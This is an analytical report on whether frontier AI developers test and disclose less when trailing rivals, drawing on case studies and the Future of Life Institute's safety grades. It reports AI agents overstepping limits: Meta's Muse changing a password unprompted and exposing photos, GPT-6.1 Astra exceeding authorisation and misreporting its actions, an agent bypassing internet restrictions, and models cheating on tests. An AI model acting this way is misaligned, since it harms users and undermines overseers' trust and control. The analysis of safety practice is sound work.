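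OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. A former employee objected that testers often worked on an earlier version of a model than the one the public received, and METR confirmed this for o3. OpenAI replied that the two versions were "basically identical". It also released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the cutting edge. That is a reasonable argument for a shorter report but a less persuasive one for publishing none, since a less capable model can still have new faults.

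OpenAI gave a less complete answer to a third complaint, from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The company had committed to training special versions of its models for dangerous tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, to see what a determined attacker could do with them. Adler doubted it was doing this with its most advanced models. OpenAI said there was no agreed method for such tests.

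OpenAI is hard to classify as a leader or a follower in the case of o3. It was behind when it released the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place in the last week of March. But METR received o3 three weeks before release, around 26 March, within days of Google's launch, so OpenAI must have planned at least part of the testing schedule while it was still first. A researcher who uses OpenAI's position on release day will record a follower that tested too little, but one who uses its position on the day it set the schedule may record a leader.

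In November 2025 Google took first place again, and OpenAI kept publishing system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* came out on 19 November, one day after Gemini 3 Pro, and covered both the model's safety training and the restrictions on what it could do on a user's computer. OpenAI also published a card for GPT-5.2 on the day it released the model. IBTimes UK reported that employees wanted more time for GPT-5.2, but they may have wanted it to improve the model's answers rather than to run more safety tests.

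OpenAI's biggest known reduction in testing time came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it was ahead both times. By May 2024, the size of its lead and the amount of money at stake had changed.

### What days of testing measure

The contrast between six months and a few days is less informative than it looks, partly because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's six months included training GPT-4 to behave better, while the shorter figure is for some testers, who had less than a week to work on o3. METR's three weeks would be a fairer figure for an outside group, but it still doesn't measure what OpenAI did internally.

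Automation adds a second difficulty. Suppose a team of testers takes 60 days on average to find a dangerous capability, with the same chance of success every day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). The last column is for automated tests, which are assumed to search ten times as fast.

| Testing time | Found by hand | Found with automation |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 11% | 69% |
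| Three weeks | 30% | 97% |
| Six months | 95% | Almost certain |

A week of automated testing beats three weeks by hand, which supports OpenAI's defence. But the last column applies only to faults that somebody has written a test for. If nobody has thought of the danger, or if finding it requires an expert to try things for weeks, the figure for one week goes back to 11%. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI is in the best position to check whether automated tests would have found them in a week.

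Incremental releases also make testing time per model harder to interpret. If OpenAI had spent two weeks testing each of the 14 models it released by mid-November 2026, the total would have been 28 weeks, slightly more than the 26 weeks it gave GPT-4, even though the time per model would have fallen by more than 90%. When a model differs little from the previous one, most of the old test results probably still hold.

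Testing commitments may stop holding without anyone noticing. Suppose a company repeats its full tests only when a model scores at least 5 points higher than the previous one, and each release adds 1 point. After ten releases, the model is 10 points better, but the company has never repeated the full tests. It can avoid this by comparing each model with the last one it fully tested, so that it repeats the tests every fifth release.

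Small updates also make it harder to say when a system card is missing. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress. It published the related safety evaluations in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October, 24 days later. The public waited about as long for Google's card on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI was the leader at the time. The update doesn't appear in lists of late cards because it had no new model name. Small updates were routine by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 followed three weeks later.

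Better measures would record which tests a developer ran, on which version, and what it did about the results. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns model cards into trading cards, which lets readers compare the safety evidence for different models and find gaps in the reporting. Independent tests after release are another option. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the start-up Gray Swan launched in late 2026. It measured how often models cheat to get a good score, and found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher's choice of test could determine whether the leaders look safer. The cheating rates seem to favour them, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

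Outside testers may also soon have more than a few weeks before each launch. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce had begun to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If that works, it will matter less how many days of access assessors get before a release and more what they are allowed to publish.

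### xAI and Grok 4

xAI has never held first place on Epoch's index, so it can't show how a company changes when it loses the lead. It can show how disclosure changes while a company stays behind. Swan notes that xAI had still published no card for Grok 3, a model from February 2025, when he wrote that year. It released Grok 4 in July without one either, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly.

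xAI made little formal reply. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. If he was right, xAI ran the tests but skipped the easier step of reporting them. A write-up takes some days of staff time and needn't delay a launch, so time pressure alone is a poor explanation. Perhaps the results were embarrassing, or nobody at xAI thought publishing them was worth the effort.

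xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after release, together with a revised safety framework. When it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, the card came out on the same day. As with Google, disclosure improved in the second half of 2025 with no improvement in position, and the new European rules are a possible common cause.

According to the Grok 4.1 model card, the rate of dishonest answers on a test of whether a model lies under pressure rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode. xAI released the model anyway. A developer can therefore disclose more without becoming more careful, and a study that checked only whether a card existed would have recorded progress.

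Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 offer an unusually clear test, because xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has said publicly where he thinks the company stands. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that Musk said on 10 November 2026 that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was worse than Claude Opus 5.5. He planned to give it to a limited group of users that week, while the company was still refining it. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If developers that are behind rush when they believe they can catch up, xAI should test Grok 5 for less time than Grok 4.8.

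### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's Muse is an agent, a program that uses a person's email, payments and other apps on their behalf. It runs on a Meta model named Muse Spark, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) incorrectly calls Muse itself a model.

According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Meta could have released a version of its agent, Muse, in April 2026. But in tests with employees, Muse sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, and the company spent months on its safety features. Then Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, released a similar agent that became popular. Three people with knowledge of an August meeting said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, feared losing ground and declared Muse ready despite the risks.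 Two of them said his deputies knew that Muse had recently changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September.

A spokesperson denied that Instinct had caused the decision and pointed to the months of delay. Vishal Shah, who runs Meta's AI products, said the extra work had brought Muse up to the company's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. But employees were still posting about faults in the week of the launch, and one wrote that the agent had bypassed its restrictions and exposed private photos.

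If the three sources are right, this is the best evidence of the effect of position in any of the episodes. Meta's chief executive and the product stayed the same over the summer, but Meta became less willing to wait after a rival pulled ahead. Meta's rank on Epoch's index would not have reflected the rival's lead, because Meta was about six months behind in models both before and after. The relevant position was in the market for agents, where a follower could still hope to come first.

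It is unclear how much safety work the decision cut off. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report from 18 November, describes internal posts about the weeks after the decision. One employee received two bank balances that weren't his. Another found that Muse had read a notification from her encrypted messaging app, and a colleague discovered that it had access to notifications on Android phones by default. A few more weeks of testing might well have caught that default.

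Still, Meta, which has no founding safety mission, waited about five months, longer than Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models. This counts against the idea that only a mission makes a company accept a long delay. Some of the wait may have had other causes, since an agent that disobeys commands is also a bad product, and a company gets more credit for describing a delay as a safety measure than for saying the product didn't work. In 2025 Meta repeatedly postponed a large model, Behemoth, because of worries that it wouldn't perform as well as promised, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns*.

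Zuckerberg argues that the two reasons coincide. He wrote a week after the launch that people will reject agents that don't do what they ask, so a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. His argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but weaker for harm to everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that market forces push companies to prevent product accidents but give them too little incentive to prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Competition should therefore do less damage to tests of whether an agent obeys its owner than to tests of whether it helps a stranger make a weapon, though Muse suggests it can damage the first kind too.

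### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found a fault much like Muse's in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cancelled the model's October release on 28 September 2026. The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had also done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

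The fault seems to have come from fixing earlier models' tendency to give up or take shortcuts when a task became difficult, which developers call laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent, Jain said in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and a model that doesn't give up is also more likely to go beyond what it has permission to do.

OpenAI appears to have used its lead to be careful. It had been first on Epoch's index since early September, although Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5 and was level by late October. OpenAI could also hold off launching without giving up much, because it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that it described as nearly as capable at a fifth of the price. Meta had no earlier agent to sell while it repaired Muse. The most practical way a lead makes caution easier may be that the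 leader's old model is still good enough to keep its customers.

But the cancellation followed serious incidents. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and five days before OpenAI's report of 25 September, another agent had bypassed the restrictions on its internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The agent in the September incident wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI had just apologised for models that exceeded their permissions and could hardly release another with a known tendency to do so. It also faced legal pressure. Mother Jones reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party.

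A follower with the same record might have made the same choice. A case in which a leader withheld a faulty model in a quiet month would be better evidence that being ahead explains the choice, but none of the twelve episodes fits that description.

Independent researchers welcomed the decision with reservations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how the company made them. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

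OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut (Mint, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Since GPT-6.1 was due in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day as the model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the card's findings that the model was close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

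That weakness is uncomfortably close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, though it may be milder, and OpenAI did disclose it. Without scores for the cancelled model, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted a little more of it as Anthropic caught up. OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases, but outsiders cannot confirm that either without seeing its internal schedules.

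### The bias in leaked cases

Most of the evidence on shortened tests, including the reports on Bard, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5.2 and Muse, came from employees and testers who spoke to journalists. They have little reason to contact a journalist when testing goes well. The favorable evidence comes from the companies themselves, which announced the delay of Muse and explained the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

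Leaks are also more likely at some companies than at others. Suppose leaders and followers each release 20 models, and leaders rush 4 while followers rush 10. If journalists learn of half the leaders' cases but only a tenth of the followers', they will report two rushed releases by leaders and one by a follower. Readers would conclude that leaders are more careless, although followers rushed two and a half times as often. Something like this may be happening with OpenAI, which has more former employees and more reporters watching it than most of its rivals. The table at the start of the section contains no Chinese developers.

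Missing system cards don't have this problem, because anyone can compare a card's date with the model's release date. A researcher could do this for every frontier model since 2023, not just those that caused a scandal. If followers were late with 40% of their cards and leaders with 20%, she would need about 80 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are few leaders, so collecting that many releases could take several years, and laws such as SB 53 may have removed most of the difference by then.

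### Which view each episode fits

| Episode | View it fits best | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA held back, then Bard | Leaders can afford caution and followers cut corners | Google also had search income to protect |
| GPT-4 | Leaders can afford caution | Fits the mission view too, if OpenAI counts as a mission firm |
| GPT-4o | A close race erodes safety at every position | Awkward for the view that leaders are careful |
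| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Followers cut corners | Google called the release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | Followers cut corners, weakly | OpenAI said the model wasn't at the cutting edge |
| o3 | A close race, or followers cut corners | OpenAI lost first place at about the time METR began its tests |
| Grok 4 | Followers cut corners, or mission matters | Publishing finished tests takes little time |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None of the four | A follower disclosed more, perhaps because of new laws |
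| GPT-5.2 | Followers cut corners, weakly | Staff may have wanted a better model rather than a safer one |
| Muse | Followers cut corners when they can still win | Meta disputes the account, and its long delay counts against the mission view |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Leaders can afford caution | It followed serious incidents, and mission and position can't be separated if OpenAI counts as a mission firm |
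| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | Punctual disclosure of a weakness, in a close race |

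## Whether safety grades follow capability rank

Published safety grades are less selective than a list of reported rushed releases, because the same reviewers judge many developers on the same questions. Journalists miss some rushed releases, so a list of them can't show how careful the whole industry is. If only the leaders have room to be cautious, the developers with the best models should also get the best grades.

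### How the AI Safety Index works

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the index's fourth.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
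| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies risks and who decides about them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, voluntary commitments, positions on new laws |

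The institute's staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A− as 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. Each domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

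Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Reviewers choose their own weights within each domain. If they weighted the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators would count for 1/60.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed. It also has to assume that companies report truthfully, and it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has disclosed too little about them.

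A winter edition came out in December 2025, but a Winter 2026 edition does not seem to be out yet. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects.

### The rank correlation

The table lists the Summer 2026 scores alongside the ECI score of each company's best model, using Epoch AI's data for models released by 3 June 2026. OpenAI ranks first on the ECI because Claude Fable 5 came out six days after that cutoff.

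| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Best model | ECI | Capability rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 7 | 4 |
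| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies and differences in rank *d*, it equals

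1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 12, so for all nine companies the correlation is 1 − 72/720 = 0.90.

Much of this correlation could come from the gap between the top three developers and the other six. To check, we can rank those six from 1 to 6 on both measures. The squared differences in rank are 1 for Meta, 4 for Z.ai, 4 for Alibaba, 1 for xAI, and 0 for DeepSeek and Mistral. They sum to 10, which gives a correlation of 1 − 60/210 = 0.71.

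Also leaving out the companies at the bottom further weakens the link between safety grades and capability rank. The last column gives the probability that two unrelated rankings would be at least this similar, calculated by counting all possible rankings.

| Companies included | Rank correlation | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| The six below the top three | 0.71 | 7% |
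| Those six without Mistral | 0.50 | 23% |
| Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI | 0 | 54% |

The most capable companies get the best grades and the least capable get the worst, but capability doesn't predict the order of grades among the four in the middle. Including Mistral also strengthens the correlation, because it is last on both lists. The institute picked companies partly by capability, but it also wanted at least one from Europe. Moonshot, whose best model in early June scored slightly higher than Z.ai's, isn't in the index.

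### How little nine companies can show

A rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.6 to 0.98 for all nine companies. For the six, it is −0.2 to 0.97, which is consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one.

Small differences in the grades can also change the result a lot. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba, and one reviewer could have reversed their order by grading one company slightly differently in one domain. If the two swapped places, the correlation would rise from 0.71 to 0.89 among the six companies and from 0 to 0.6 among the middle four.

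The capability ranks are no more certain. In the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used in early July, Meta's Muse Spark ranked above Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Using that order would raise the correlation for all nine developers to 0.93.

Using a different measure of capability can change the correlation much more. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports ratings from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic was first with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494, OpenAI with 1,481, Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. For these six companies, the correlation with the safety scores is 0.94 using the ECI but only 0.60 using Arena. Most of the drop is due to xAI, which is second on Arena but fifth of the six on safety. However, Arena's top four were nearly level, since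 the 22-point gap between first and fourth means the leader would win only about 53% of votes between them.

Google's capability rank is also less secure than the table suggests. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model at 51 or above on its index by mid-July. Google was not among them, but Z.ai, xAI and Meta were, and all three score far below Google on safety. They reached that level after the reviewers received their evidence, so the count doesn't contradict the June ranking. But it shows that Google could lose its place in the capability order within weeks, much faster than anyone could rebuild a safety programme.

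### Anthropic's score compared with its capability

In a line of best fit through the other eight companies, the safety score rises by about 0.11 for each point on the ECI. The line predicts a score of 1.73 for a company at Anthropic's level, but Anthropic scored 2.66, which is 0.93 higher. That gap is a crude estimate of *m*, which in the formula from the invented example is the difference a mission makes at a given position.

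The estimate is very uncertain. The eight companies are so scattered around the line that a 95% range for a ninth company's score would run from about 0.6 to 2.9, and Anthropic falls inside it. Google DeepMind is also well above the line, by 0.63, so something other than Anthropic's mission can raise a company's score that much. Counting OpenAI as a second mission firm adds little support for the mission explanation, because a line through the remaining seven predicts 2.05 for OpenAI, which scored 2.28.

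The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with evidence up to 8 November 2025, gives some support to the mission view. Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Seven months later the order was the same, and none of the three scores had changed by more than 0.07. Anthropic's score barely changed even though the reviewers criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause.

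OpenAI was first on the ECI on both dates when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so Google's time in first place between the two editions is a weaker test than it seems. In both editions, Anthropic outscored the public leader on safety while trailing it by three to four ECI points, or about three months, so neither shows how Anthropic scores when it leads. Anthropic may already have been leading in private in June 2026, since it had Mythos-class models by then. If so, the safety and capability rankings match exactly for the top three, and Anthropic's first place on safety fits the view that leaders have room to be cautious as well as it fits the mission explanation.

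### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its founding mission and home country stay the same. Between the editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth on safety and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. (Alibaba also rose two places, but only because xAI and DeepSeek dropped below it; its own score fell.) Meta's and xAI's capability ranks had each moved in the same direction as their safety ranks. On the ECI, Meta rose from last of the eight companies in November to fifth in June, while xAI fell from third to sixth.

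The next table does this for all eight companies that appear in both editions. The gaps are in ECI points behind OpenAI, which led on both dates.

| Company | Safety score, Winter 2025 | Safety score, Summer 2026 | Change in score | Gap, 8 November 2025 | Gap, 3 June 2026 | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 17.26 | 9.15 | −8.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
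| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 3.36 | 3.98 | +0.62 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 9.00 | 10.86 | +1.86 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 5.52 | 8.16 | +2.64 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 4.45 | 7.10 | +2.65 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 3.38 | 9.62 | +6.24 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 5.30 | 12.47 | +7.17 |

The only company that caught up with OpenAI is also the only one whose safety score rose, and the two that fell furthest behind had the largest drops in their safety scores. Ranking the companies by each change gives a correlation of 0.88, which unrelated rankings would reach about 0.4% of the time. This is probably the best evidence in the index that position affects safety practice. But the comparison was exploratory, and the result depends mostly on Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Among the other five companies, the correlation is 0.5.

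Meta's and xAI's changes may also partly reflect whether they answered the survey. Meta ignored it in 2025 and answered it in 2026, and xAI did the reverse. In both editions, every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and it gives reviewers evidence about matters such as whistleblowing rules that a company may not have published. This can't explain DeepSeek's drop, since DeepSeek answered neither time. Among the six companies whose participation didn't change, the correlation is 0.71, with a 7% probability of arising by chance.

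Meta's improvement came from risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Its grade for current harms, the domain closest to actual outcomes, fell from D+ to D−. That fall may reflect older problems, because the institute had added two indicators to the domain, on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI already had an F for current harms in 2025, so its drop also came from other domains.

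Meta had meanwhile changed how it released its best model. Llama 4 Maverick, its top model in November, was open-weight, while Epoch AI lists Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. In 2025 the reviewers had asked Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, so the switch may have helped its safety grade regardless of how Muse Spark affected its place in the race.

The editions aren't strictly comparable, because two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The average score of the eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39. A harsher panel would lower everyone's score, but it wouldn't obviously explain why DeepSeek's fell by 0.55 and Anthropic's by only 0.01.

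### Two other scorings

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. OpenAI also led the ECI for most of 2025, so here the capability leader had the best safety score. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI scores higher seems to depend on the questions used.

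This study shares the index's main weakness, because it scores what companies have disclosed. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their model weights from theft. Some of them may have good security that they don't disclose, since the details could help thieves.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded only written rules. They applied 65 criteria, based on risk management in other dangerous industries, to the frameworks of twelve companies. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Even the best framework falls far short of what these researchers would expect of a safety-critical industry, so a high rank shows only that a framework is better than those of other AI developers.

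The study covers only companies that have published a framework, so it can't show whether trailing companies are less likely to have one. Agreement with the AI Safety Index would not independently confirm the study's results, because the Future of Life Institute took the index's framework indicators from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, although the institute's own reviewers set the grades.

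### Why leading need not be the cause

Companies earn credit on many of the indicators by writing documents, and those at the frontier have more reason to write them. A developer whose models are far from dangerous can delay writing a safety framework at little risk. Of the nine companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no published framework, and all four are in the bottom five on safety. Their low grades may partly reflect how little their models could do when the rules were first discussed.

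Publishing can also expose a company to criticism that less open rivals avoid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that its staff had been using the model broadly before those tests finished. The reviewers rightly objected. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they didn't disclose the information reviewers would need to criticise them for it.

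Capability and the grade for current harms have a rank correlation of 0.82 across the nine companies (tied grades share a rank). Benchmark results and incidents count for more in this domain, which suggests that paperwork doesn't fully explain the link between capability and safety grades. But a more capable model may do well on a safety benchmark because it understands the questions and instructions better, so capability could raise this grade even if the developer took no extra care.

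Money is another possible common cause. Leading models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for safety researchers, rewards for people who report faults, and grants to outside scientists, all of which the index counts. But wealth isn't enough for a good grade, though it may be needed, since Meta and Alibaba are very rich and score 1.32 and 0.87, and the much smaller Z.ai scores about the same as Alibaba.

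Region is also correlated with rank. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The five American companies in the index average 1.78 on safety, and the other four average 0.64. Part of that gap may come from differences in regulation, because Chinese companies work under binding national rules and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law to reduce the resulting bias.

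But region doesn't explain the whole correlation between capability rank and safety grade. The correlation is 0.90 among the five American companies and 0.80 among the four others. If the two rankings were unrelated within each group, both correlations would be this high less than 1% of the time.

The effect of open release is harder to separate from the effect of capability rank, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a company that publishes its weights is usually also a follower. Open release can lower a safety grade directly, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and one indicator measures protection against such retraining. Mistral made a similar point when it came last, telling the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures,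 Report Warns*.

Mistral's objection is fair for that indicator but not for most of the others. A company that publishes a model's weights can still test the model for dangerous capabilities beforehand, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Z.ai also releases its main models openly, and its score was more than twice Mistral's.
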